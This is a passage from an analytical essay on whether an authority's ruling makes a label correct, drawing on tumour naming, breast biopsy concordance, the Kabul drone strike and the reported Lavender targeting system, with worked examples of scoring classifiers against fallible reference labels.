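Nikiforov hoped that other specialists would reconsider the names of other slow-growing tumours. The largest such dispute concerns the lowest grade of prostate cancer, which pathologists call Gleason score 6 or Grade Group 1. In 2022 the urologist Scott Eggener and colleagues argued that this grade should not be called cancer. They pointed out that it almost never spreads when found alone, but that the word "cancer" frightens men into surgery or radiotherapy that can leave them incontinent or impotent.

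The pathologist Jonathan Epstein and the urologist Adam Kibel opposed the change, arguing that these tumours have features of cancer under a microscope and can grow into nearby tissue. They also worried that a man whose biopsy shows the lowest grade may have a more dangerous tumour elsewhere in the prostate, because the needle samples only a small part of it. If his doctor tells him that he doesn't have cancer, he may stop coming for the tests that would find that tumour.

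The two sides still disagreed in 2025, and pathologists were still reporting the lowest grade as cancer. That year, researchers using American cancer records reported that about one in six men whose biopsies showed only this grade had other signs, such as a high level of the blood marker PSA, that put them at intermediate or high risk. Opponents can cite this as a reason to keep the name. Supporters can answer that doctors should act on those signs whatever they call the biopsy result, and already monitor people with conditions that are not cancer.

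The comparison with NIFTP supports the opponents on one point. A pathologist diagnoses NIFTP after the tumour has been removed and can inspect its whole capsule, whereas a biopsy leaves nearly all of the prostate unseen. A new name would not make a biopsy less likely to miss a dangerous tumour. Waiting until surgeons had removed the prostate would solve this problem, but by then the patient would have had the operation the new name was meant to spare him.

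The supporters' case is stronger on overtreatment, though monitoring has already become much more common under the old name. A vote on terminology can't settle the factual question of whether a new name would spare more men unnecessary treatment than it would cause to drop out of follow-up. How many missed cancers would be acceptable is a value judgement, as it was for the thyroid panel.

### Breast biopsies and a panel of three

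The thyroid panel changed a category, but a panel can also decide which cases belong in existing categories. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), three experts independently read slides from 240 breast biopsies, then met to agree on a diagnosis wherever they had differed. Their consensus became the reference standard for 115 practising pathologists from eight US states, who each read 60 of the slides, for a total of 6,900 readings.

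The pathologists matched the consensus in 75.3% of their readings, but agreement varied widely by diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts.

| Consensus diagnosis | Practising pathologists who agreed | The experts' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|
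| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Before their discussions, the three experts were unanimous on 75% of the biopsies. Their individual readings matched the eventual consensus 90.3% of the time, but they had an advantage over the other pathologists because they had helped decide that consensus. Even so, when the consensus diagnosis was atypia, one in five of the experts' individual readings differed from it.

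These figures aren't error rates for ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, and gave the pathologists one slide per biopsy and no chance to ask for a second opinion. They also acknowledge having no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. When they replaced the panel's answer in 17 disputed cases with the most common answer among the practising pathologists, the results barely changed.

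One of the cancers shows why a consensus can still be better evidence than a vote. Most of the slide showed DCIS, but in one tiny spot cells had broken out of the duct. Two of the three experts missed this at first, so a majority vote on the first readings would have labelled the case DCIS. The panel confirmed the spot when they met. The discussion improved the label because one expert had seen something that was on the slide.

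Atypia is different because its boundaries divide a continuum. An editorial on the study, which CLP quotes, says that breast tissue ranges gradually from normal to invasive cancer, but doctors need separate diagnoses to prescribe treatment. If a biopsy is close to the line between atypia and DCIS, two experts may see the same cells and disagree only about where the line is. Hart would probably put such a biopsy in the penumbra, where the panel's consensus may be the only thing that makes one label correct.

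### Mushrooms, tables and constructed labels

The two panels fit the claim by Högberg and colleagues that every ground truth is a human construction. That claim might seem to imply that a constructed label can't be mistaken, since there is nothing for it to be mistaken about.

That inference doesn't follow from their argument that experts who contradict one another can't be neutral sensors, though it may seem to. The argument shows only that experts are unreliable sensors. Two thermometers can disagree even though the room has a temperature.

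Högberg and colleagues' mushroom example also counts against the inference. They ask whether the compiler "introduced errors" by recording mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That could have introduced errors only if some of those mushrooms were safe to eat regardless of what the compiler wrote.

Suppose a dataset of this kind has 100 mushrooms: 50 edible, 40 poisonous and 10 of unknown edibility, of which 6 are in fact harmless. A classifier that is right about every mushroom would score 94%, because the dataset labels those 6 poisonous. A classifier that reproduces the dataset's labels would score 100% but be right about only 94 mushrooms. If the compiler had headed the column "not known to be safe", all 10 labels would have been correct, and the second classifier would have been right about all 100 mushrooms. Keeping "unknown" as a third category would have let later researchers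 choose between the two meanings.

Coleman and Leiter reply that people make tables, but tables don't depend on what anyone believes. The same reply applies here, because people compiled the mushroom dataset, but no entry in it can make a mushroom poisonous.

Coleman and Leiter make a similar point about words. English speakers could have called water "wetski", since the choice of word is pure convention. On the realist view of meaning, once speakers have attached the word to a substance with a certain chemical structure, they can be wrong about whether a glass contains it. Coleman and Leiter doubt this view as a general theory of meaning, and "carcinoma" shows why it doesn't fit every word, since pathologists changed what it covers by agreement. But they also agreed on criteria that a tumour can fail to meet. If a pathologist reports a NIFTP and misses a spot where the tumour has broken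 through its capsule, the report is wrong by the panel's definition, even if nobody looks at the slide again.

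## Military targeting: a commander's determination and a person's actual status

When a commander orders an air strike on a suspected fighter, the commander is the designated authority and the label is the man's status, which determines whether the law protected him from attack. The commander can get that status wrong, just as an authority can get an asylum seeker's age wrong, but the man seldom survives to dispute it. The strike may also destroy much of the evidence about him, whereas a pathologist who doubts an old diagnosis can re-examine the slide.

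### Who is a civilian

The law of armed conflict defines civilians by exclusion. *Civilian person*, an entry in a casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a levée en masse (inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader). In a war between a state and an armed group, it defines a civilian as anyone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group.

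In a war between states, combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. The enemy may attack them even when they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Nobody may attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that people who do so are still civilians but lose their protection while they take part. An enemy may shoot a farmer planting a roadside bomb, but not one selling vegetables to soldiers.

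A person's status therefore depends on what he has joined and what he is doing. Joining an army depends partly on official decisions, since a recruit becomes a soldier when his army enlists him. An opposing commander who is considering an attack on him has no part in that decision and can only try to find out whether the army made it. This is much harder with armed groups, which seldom publish lists of members.

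### The presumption in case of doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to consider that person a civilian. The ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) reports that 169 states had accepted the Protocol by April 2010. The United States and Israel have not ratified it.

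The presumption governs how soldiers must treat someone but does not change his status. A fighter in ordinary clothes whom nobody can identify is still a fighter. The rule resembles the mushroom compiler's policy of recording unknown specimens as poisonous, because both are meant to err on the safer side. If a developer built a dataset by labeling everyone whom soldiers had treated as a civilian "civilian", some labels would be false even if every soldier had followed the rule.

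States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares their military manuals. Britain's applies the presumption only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway's allows an attack if the person is more likely than not a lawful target. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. If the intelligence makes it 60% likely that a man is a fighter, Norwegian soldiers may attack him and French soldiers presumably may not, though the facts about him are the same. Sari thinks any fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification.

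The test for whether an attacker acted lawfully differs from the test for the target's status. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible" to verify the target. Sari recounts that the states negotiating the Protocol rejected a duty to ensure correct identification because they thought it unrealistic. In the 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. A commander can therefore kill a civilian without breaking the law, or break it by bombing a house on a guess even if the person killed is a fighter.

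### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, attacked the airport and killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a charity based in California. The missile killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

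General Frank McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, which oversaw American operations in Afghanistan, explained in a briefing how the car became a target (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, about imminent attacks. Several reports mentioned a white Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when Ahmadi's car arrived there, and the drones followed the car for eight hours.

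The table lists the main events in McKenzie's timeline and how investigators or reporters later explained them. The explanation of the supposed explosives comes from the New York Times, as cited in The Week's *Pentagon admits August drone strike killed 10 Afghans, likely no ISIS-K operatives*.

| Local time | What the drones filmed | How the strike team read it | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
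| 8:52 am | The car stops at the compound and two men collect a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K base | Reporters found that Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home; McKenzie still linked the compound to ISIS-K |
| 11:19 am | Three men unload bags and jugs at a second compound | Apparently a match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The compound included the charity's office |
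| 2:00–3:47 pm | Men load the boot of the car | Explosives | Probably water bottles |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport | A threat that could reach the airport in moments | Ahmadi had come home |
| 4:53 pm | The missile causes an unexpectedly large fireball | A second explosion, from a bomb in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The commander of the strike team had the authority to fire. He wrongly labelled Ahmadi's car an imminent threat and wrongly believed that no civilians were nearby, when there were children in the courtyard whom nobody had labelled as threats.

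Central Command announced that its drone strike in Kabul had eliminated "an imminent ISIS-K threat" to the airport, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). About six hours after the strike, the command acknowledged that civilians might have died but did not withdraw the label. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". Roll Call's *Pentagon admits Kabul drone strike killed only civilians* (2021) reports that officials defended the strike until news reports cast doubt on it.

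McKenzie withdrew the label on 17 September, 19 days after the strike. He said it was "unlikely" that the car or the people killed had any link to ISIS-K or had posed a direct threat to American forces. The strike team had reviewed its footage as soon as it heard reports of civilian casualties, and had found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. That discovery led McKenzie to order an investigation, which reviewed all the available footage, analysed the fireball and drew on the New York Times's reporting.

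In the same briefing, McKenzie said that the strike team had reached "reasonable certainty" that the car was a threat. He could also call the strike a mistake without contradicting himself, because the first statement described the team's state of mind and the second described the car. If the team's designation had made the car a threat, his investigators would have needed to find only a record of that designation.

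### A true report about the wrong car

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of the law and called the strike "an honest mistake", according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

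Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Once analysts suspected the car, they took containers in the boot for explosives, which then seemed to confirm the suspicion. But footage that looked suspicious only because they already suspected the driver added very little evidence against him.

In remarks quoted by Janes, he said the inference from the intelligence to "that house, and that car" had probably failed, though he did not think the intelligence itself was bad. An accurate warning about a white Corolla is weak evidence about any particular one. For example, if 1,000 white Corollas were on the road in Kabul that day, one of them carrying a bomb, and 2% of the innocent ones behaved as suspiciously as Ahmadi's, about 20 innocent cars would fit the pattern along with the one carrying the bomb. A car that fit the pattern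 would then have roughly a one in 21 chance of carrying the bomb.

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that such errors are not simply honest mistakes of the moment, because a drone strike involves complex analysis, unlike a soldier firing at a speeding car. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports Said's point that he had weeks to study the same data the team had to assess in hours. Said and Just Security disagree about how much to blame the people and procedures behind the strike, but neither thinks Ahmadi was a threat.

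### The reported accuracy of Lavender

The label behind the Kabul strike was checked in detail afterward, whereas Israel's army reportedly relied on tens of thousands of labels after checking only a sample. +972 Magazine (2024), an Israeli publication, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff concluded that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved its use on a large scale.

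One of the officers said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). Another, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said that the checks for the machine's mistakes were broader at first but had shrunk to confirming that the target was a man. Under the American manual that Sari cites, being a man of military age is not enough to justify an attack, though the manual does not bind Israel.

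The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. If the army is right, the 90% figure describes leads that analysts then investigated, and the strikes may have had a lower error rate. If the officers are right, people Lavender marked were bombed after very little further checking. The officers are anonymous and the army has an interest in the answer, so outsiders can't settle this without the targeting records.

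If the officers reported the 90% correctly, it is what machine-learning researchers call precision, the share of marked people who really belong to the category. It isn't accuracy, the share of all cases labeled correctly, because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked. The sample therefore can't show how many members the system missed.

Precision and accuracy can be far apart. In a population of 1,000,000 with 40,000 members of armed groups, a system that marks 30,000 people as members and is right about 27,000 of them has a precision of 90%. It wrongly marks 3,000 people and misses 13,000 members, so it mislabels 16,000 people in all, and its accuracy is 98.4%. A system that marked nobody would have an accuracy of 96%.

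The sample was also fairly small. If the staff checked 300 people, chance could easily have moved the result by about three percentage points in either direction. A bigger problem is that the staff compared Lavender's marks with their own judgement. The 90% is therefore how often they agreed with Lavender, and how close that is to its actual accuracy depends on how often the staff were right. If they relied on the same intercepts and phone records as the system, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

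The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, but not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a lawful target. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so someone could work for it without belonging to its armed wing. The staff reportedly confirmed an affiliation for 90 of every 100 people. If 15 of those 90 had only civilian jobs, 75 would be lawful targets and the error rate would be 25%, not 10%. It is unclear from the officers' account how the staff classified such people.

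The 90% result also dates from the first weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. If the army later marked people on weaker evidence, the result would not apply to them.

Officers' approvals would make a worse reference standard than the staff's sample. Suppose Lavender is wrong about ten of every 100 people it marks, and two of those ten are women. An officer who checks only that each target is a man rejects the two women and approves the other 98 people. Scored against his approvals, the system is 98% accurate, even though eight of the 98 men do not belong to any armed group.

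### What a commander's ruling could settle

Sari helps to locate these errors by dividing the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and confirming that the person or object in the weapon's path is the one the attacker assessed (individuation). The first two parts establish facts about a suspected target, and characterisation applies a legal category to those facts.

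The legal question in Kabul was easy, since almost any lawyer would agree that someone driving a bomb towards the airport was a lawful target. The team was wrong about what was in Ahmadi's car and whether it was the car in the reports, and a commander's order could not change what the car contained.

The case for saying that a commander's decision makes a label correct is strongest when the facts are known but the legal category is vague. Suppose everyone agrees that a civilian is driving ammunition from a distant depot to a store some way behind the front. Delivering it to soldiers who are firing would count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and working in the factory that made it would not, but lawyers could disagree about this journey. Hart might place it in the penumbra of the rule, where the commander has to choose and there is no settled law to get wrong.

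But even there, it doesn't follow that the commander's choice makes the label correct. Another commander in the same army might decide the opposite about an identical driver the next day, and an international court might later disagree with both. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not treat the commander's characterisation as final. They looked for credible intelligence that there had been military targets inside the walls and, as Sari notes, found none.

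A commander's approval makes some labels correct, such as "on the approved list." Under the NATO procedure that Sari describes, officials validate possible targets, and the commander then approves a list of targets and thereby orders his forces to engage them. He can also restrict attacks on a target, perhaps for political reasons, but under NATO doctrine a restricted target is still a valid military target.

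A target can stop being a military objective while it is still on the approved list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. If nobody updates the list, the headquarters is still correctly labelled an "approved target" even though the label "military objective" is now false. The Danish and Norwegian manuals therefore require commanders to keep reassessing targets after approving them.

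### Machines and proxies

Weapons that select their own targets divide the work differently between people and machines. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of enemy systems, and dives on a match. People have already decided that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. The drone determines whether a particular signal comes from one, using the radar emissions that define the category.

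Other weapons recognise targets by features that only tend to accompany the relevant status, such as a vehicle's shape. Sari warns that the reliability of these weapons depends on how closely such features match the legal category. Classifying people is harder, because membership of an armed group has no visible shape. A program might become very good at recognising a pattern of phone calls that fighters often make and still misclassify a fighter's brother who makes the same calls.

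The ICRC argues that machines must never determine whether an attack is lawful, because this requires human judgement in context. Sari replies that the treaty does not reserve these tasks for humans, and that what matters is whether a machine can perform them to the required standard. They disagree about who should decide, but on either view the decision-maker can be wrong about the target's actual status.

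### When the commander holds the evidence

Defenders of a commander's label can point out that outsiders have not seen the intelligence behind it. Intercepted calls and informants' reports may be the best evidence about a target, and publishing them could expose the people and methods that produced them. McKenzie's investigation was highly classified, and Said kept his full report secret for the same reason, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The Intercept (2021) reported that Said released a one-page summary of his findings but did not share the specific intelligence. A critic who disputes a label without that material may be less well informed than the commander.

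This is a good reason to treat the label as evidence, and sometimes as the best available. But it depends on the commander having better evidence than anyone else, and in Kabul he did not. McKenzie had nobody on the ground near the strike, and the drones could film containers going into a car but not what was in them. Ahmadi's colleagues knew what his job was, and his relatives knew that children were in the courtyard.

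The absence of the feared attack is also weak evidence that a strike hit the right target. McKenzie said that the "silence" of thwarted attacks should count for something. But if no car bomb goes off after a strike, the strike may have destroyed the bomb, the closed airport gates may have kept it away, or there may never have been one. A commander who killed the wrong man could therefore mistake the quiet for proof that he had identified the target correctly.

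The main problem with deferring to commanders is that nobody records their errors. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, said that public attention set the Kabul strike apart from many others in the war. If reporters had not investigated, Ahmadi might still be in the records as an ISIS-K threat, and a developer who trained a classifier on those records would teach it that men like him are threats. As with the defendants whom judges kept in jail, nobody could observe what he would have done next.

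If a command carries out 200 strikes and 20 of them hit the wrong person, its true error rate is 10%. If reporters investigate 15 of the strikes and expose five mistakes, the error rate in the corrected record is 2.5%. The rate among the strikes they investigated is 33%, but that is no better as an estimate, because reporters choose strikes that already look wrong.

Better review is possible despite secrecy. Said was outside the strike team's chain of command and could read the classified material. Reviewers with the same access could examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and interview any witnesses they can reach. This would estimate the error rate much better than waiting for scandals, though military reviewers might share the strike team's assumptions, and the public would still have to trust them.

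Some strikes will leave no witnesses or useful records, so the commander's label may be the only one anyone ever has. It would be more honest for a developer to record "designated as a threat" in one column and "unknown" in a separate column for actual status than to enter the label as the person's status. If a relative or a document later turns up, someone can fill in the second column without changing the first.

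## How the cases compare, and how one classifier scores under each definition

General McKenzie withdrew the label on Zemari Ahmadi's car once investigators knew more about what had been in it. Similar evidence could turn up in most of the seven cases, but is unlikely to in *Riggs*, where nobody disputed what had happened. The cases also differ in who controls the definition that a ruling applies.

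| Case | Who defines the category | Who decides the case | Does the ruling change anyone's status? | What could show the ruling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line calls and strikes | The sport's rule-makers | An umpire or a tracking system | Yes, it settles the point or the count | A recording of the ball's path |
| *Riggs v. Palmer* | The legislature, and judges through the common law | The state's highest court | Yes, it gave the aunts the farm | Legal argument |
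| Human rights rulings | The states that signed the Convention, and the Court through its case law | A Chamber or the Grand Chamber | Yes, it binds the state | Legal argument, or facts missing from the file |
| Age disputes | Parliament | Social workers, or a court if someone challenges them | Yes, it settles who must house the person | A reliable birth record |
| Tumour boards | Medical bodies define the stages of cancer; nobody officially defines "best treatment" | The board | It sets the recommendation, which the patient may refuse | An overlooked test result, a trial or the patient's own wishes |
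| Thyroid tumours | The World Health Organization, after an expert panel's proposal | A pathologist | Yes, it decides whether the patient has an official cancer diagnosis | A second look at the tumour |
| Military targeting | States, through treaties and practice | A commander | It authorises an attack, but a civilian keeps his legal protection | Evidence about the person, if any survives |

All seven rulings have official effects, but a false label can have the same effects as a true one, so the last column matters more. A camera operator could show that a line call was wrong without an opinion about the rules of tennis, and a registrar could do the same for an age assessment. Showing that *Riggs* was wrong would take a legal argument, and tumour boards fall somewhere in between.

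Such evidence also survives more often in some cases than in others, so a developer could correct a thyroid dataset much more easily than a targeting one. Scarcer evidence makes the commander's label harder to check but doesn't affect whether it is true.

In most rows, the people who define the category don't decide the cases. The main exception is a high court, whose reading of a rule can become part of the rule. A pathologist's mistake makes one label wrong, but a developer may have to recheck every label in the dataset if the definition changes.

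Some authorities also deliberately favor one answer when they are unsure. Officers must treat a young person whose age is in doubt as a child, and soldiers must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. These authorities can be expected to make many more mistakes in one direction than in the other, so a single error rate describes them poorly.

### Two classifiers and a fallible authority

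Suppose 300 of 1,000 cases are truly positive and the other 700 are negative. "Positive" could mean malignant, under 18 or a lawful target. The authority's sensitivity is 0.90, so it correctly labels 270 of the 300 positives. Its specificity is 0.95, so it correctly labels 665 of the 700 negatives. It is right in 935 cases, or 93.5%.

Classifier A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, so its accuracy is 95%. Its errors are independent of the authority's given the true label. In other words, among truly positive cases, A is no more likely to go wrong where the authority did than anywhere else, and the same holds among truly negative ones. The expected numbers are:

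| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 256.5 | 631.75 | 888.25 |
| Both wrong | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Only A right | 28.5 | 33.25 | 61.75 |
| Only the authority right | 13.5 | 33.25 | 46.75 |

A and the authority agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 891.5 cases, so agreement is 89.2%.

To get a general formula, let π be the share of cases that are truly positive. Let s and c be the authority's sensitivity and specificity, and s′ and c′ the classifier's. In a truly positive case, both are right with probability ss′ and both are wrong with probability (1 − s)(1 − s′). Doing the same for negative cases and weighting by how common each type is gives

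agreement = π[ss′ + (1 − s)(1 − s′)] + (1 − π)[cc′ + (1 − c)(1 − c′)]

For classifier A this is 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.905 = 0.8915.

Classifier B copies the authority's labels but flips a random 2% of them, so its agreement is 98%. It is correct when it copies a right label (0.935 × 0.98) or flips a wrong one (0.065 × 0.02), so its accuracy is 91.8%.

Which classifier is better depends on the definition. If the authority's verdict makes the label correct, B scores 98% and A scores 89.2%. If the verdict only reports a fact, A scores 95% and B scores 91.8%. Under this second definition, a developer who chose B for its agreement with the authority would get about 32 more wrong labels in every 1,000 cases. She would also have counted about 62 of A's correct labels as errors because the authority was wrong in those cases.

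A change of reference standard can matter far more than this in practice. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* describes models that assign subject categories to scientific documents. Their performance was measured by F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For narrow categories, F1 was about 0.54 against labels from the system in operation and about 0.03 against independently verified labels. Scores for how the models ranked the categories fell less, so the models had learned something about the documents even though nearly all their final labels were wrong by the independent standard.

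### When the mistakes overlap

The formula for A depends on independent errors. If there are only two labels, a simpler formula covers every case:

agreement = 1 − e − e′ + 2b

Here e and e′ are the error rates of the authority and the classifier, and b is the share of cases in which both are wrong. The formula needs the last term because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. With 14 types of terrain, two wrong labels could differ, so the formula would no longer hold.

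The authority makes 65 mistakes and A makes 50. If their errors are independent, they share only about three. Agreement would be 88.5% if they shared none, 93.5% if they shared 25, and 98.5% if all of A's mistakes were also the authority's, which is higher than B's agreement. A's accuracy is 95% regardless of how many mistakes they share.

Overlap is likely whenever the classifier and the authority rely on the same evidence, as when age-estimation software and social workers both judge age from faces. Training a classifier on the authority's rulings adds to the problem, because the classifier also learns the authority's habits.

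Knowing how often the authority is right doesn't solve this. If a developer knows only that the authority's accuracy is 93.5% and that B agrees with it 98% of the time, B's accuracy could be anywhere from 91.5% to 95.5%. A agrees with the authority 89.2% of the time, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 82.7% to 95.7%.

Investigating only the cases where A and the authority disagree is a way to learn more with less work. When they agree on a yes-or-no label, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't affect which is more accurate. A alone is right in 61.75 cases and the authority alone in 46.75, so A's accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher. The investigator needs better evidence than the authority had, such as a birth record, and shouldn't know whose label is whose. She should report agreement using the original labels, because changing only disputed labels can inflate it,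 as Watson's second review showed.

### When the authority would not repeat itself

Suppose the correct label is whatever the authority would rule, and the authority would rule positive 80% of the time if it heard the same case many times with no memory of the earlier hearings. A classifier that always answers "positive" would match 80% of those rulings on average, the highest expected agreement any answer can achieve, while one that always answers "negative" would match 20%. A classifier that imitates the authority by answering "positive" at random 80% of the time would match only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

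The same limit applies to a whole dataset. If the authority would always repeat its ruling in 600 of 1,000 cases, and would repeat it 80% of the time in the other 400, the highest expected agreement is 92%. The remaining 8% is due to the authority's inconsistency, not to any fault in the classifier.

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) build a similar model for labels set by a majority of experts. They assume that another expert with the same training will choose the majority label as often as the original experts did. If three of five experts chose that label, her expected score on such cases is 60%.

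The test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, with three other radiologists for comparison. Where the five were unanimous, the other three matched them about 95% of the time. Where the five split three to two, the match rate was about 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

These split cases can also make a weak model look as accurate as an expert. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices visible on the X-rays, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on unanimous cases to 0.72 on the most divided ones. The models scored about 0.76 on the divided cases, slightly better than the radiologists, although GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind the radiologists on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement.

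They go too far, though, when they write that if two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present, "even an answer selected by a random coin flip cannot be wrong". The coin flip's answer will match one doctor's, but it may still be wrong about the patient. If a later test finds the disease, the doctor who missed it was wrong, and so was the coin flip's answer if it matched hers.

The 80% limit also depends on which hypothetical ruling counts. If the label is the majority of five independent hearings, "positive" is correct about 94% of the time. If it is the ruling the authority would give most often, "positive" is correct. If the label reports an independent fact, the authority's inconsistent rulings include errors, and a classifier could be right every time.

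### Scoring a probability

When the target is an unstable ruling, it makes more sense for the classifier to output a probability than a yes or no. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the probability the classifier gave to a positive ruling and the actual ruling, counted as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Lower scores are better.

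If the authority rules positive with probability p and the classifier forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the authority's inconsistency, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (f − p)² is the classifier's own error, which is zero when the classifier forecasts the true probability. With p = 0.8, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, a forecast of 100% has 0.20, and a forecast of 51% has about 0.24. Simple agreement would count all three as the same "positive" answer.

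Authorities rarely hear a case twice, but a developer can still test the forecasts. She can collect the cases that received a forecast of about 80% and check whether about 80% of the rulings were positive.

The share of judges voting for a violation isn't quite the same as these probabilities. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes on 17,604 alleged violations at the European Court of Human Rights, only about 7% of which split the judges. In a five-to-two decision for a violation, the share is 71%. But if each of seven judges independently had a 71% chance of voting for a violation, a majority would do so about 89% of the time. Judges also discuss a case before they vote, so 89% is only a rough estimate of the chance that a rehearing would find a violation.

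### One classifier under four theories of law

Suppose the 1,000 cases are legal claims and 100 of them lie in Hart's penumbra. Classifier A correctly labels 95% of the other 900, and the court makes mistakes in those 900 at the same rates as before. For the 100 penumbral claims, A forecasts an 80% chance of success for 50 and a 40% chance for the other 50. The court allows 40 of the first 50 and 20 of the other 50.

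| What makes the label correct | What the developer scores | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| The court's ruling (Holmes) | All 1,000 rulings | 87.2% agreement |
| Settled law, where there is any (Hart) | 900 settled cases, and forecasts for the other 100 | 95% accuracy, and a Brier score of 0.20 |
| The best-justified answer (Dworkin) | An expert panel's answers to all 1,000 | 93% by one panel, 91% by another |
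| A legal fact that nobody may know (Moore) | Only the 900 cases, if their labels are right | Between 85.5% and 95.5% overall |

The Holmes score counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes", which gives 70 matches in the 100 hard cases. A follower of Holmes would probably prefer to score probabilities in all 1,000 cases, because clients want to know their chances.

For Hart, there was no correct label for A to find in the 100 cases, so it would be unfair to mark A wrong there. A's Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a program that gave every claim a 60% chance, shows that it could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones. The score doesn't measure whether the court's reasons were good.

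Hart's method needs two safeguards. Courts can be wrong about settled law, so the developer can't just copy the 900 labels from the rulings. She also has to identify the penumbra before she sees A's answers. A makes 45 mistakes in the 900 cases, and if she decided afterwards that 20 of those mistakes were on borderline cases, A's accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.2% with no change in the classifier.

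For Dworkin, nearly all 1,000 claims have a right answer, so setting the hard ones aside would leave out the most important part of the work. The developer should score A against the answer that best fits and justifies past practice. Suppose a panel of lawyers works out those answers, and A matches the panel in 75 of the hard cases. Adding the 855 settled cases A gets right, it scores 93%.

One objection is that Dworkin's method seems to replace one authority with another, because someone must still decide which answer is best justified. Suppose another panel agrees about the settled cases but answers 30 of the hard ones differently, and A matched the original panel in 25 of those 30. Against the new panel's answers, A matches only 55 of the hard cases and scores 91%.

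Dworkin could reply that temperature isn't a matter of opinion just because somebody has to read the thermometer. The panel can likewise be wrong, and a critic can show this by pointing to a precedent it misread or a principle it applied unevenly. But a second thermometer can expose a misreading without any argument about what temperature is, while the only check on a panel is more legal argument. The 93% therefore measures agreement with the panel, and it measures accuracy only if the panel found the best answers.

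The developer can still make the panel's answers more trustworthy by having the panel work without knowing how the court ruled or what A said, and write down its reasons. If a second panel disagrees with the first in 30 cases, the score can change by at most three percentage points, so she can report a range instead of a single figure.

### Correcting for known errors

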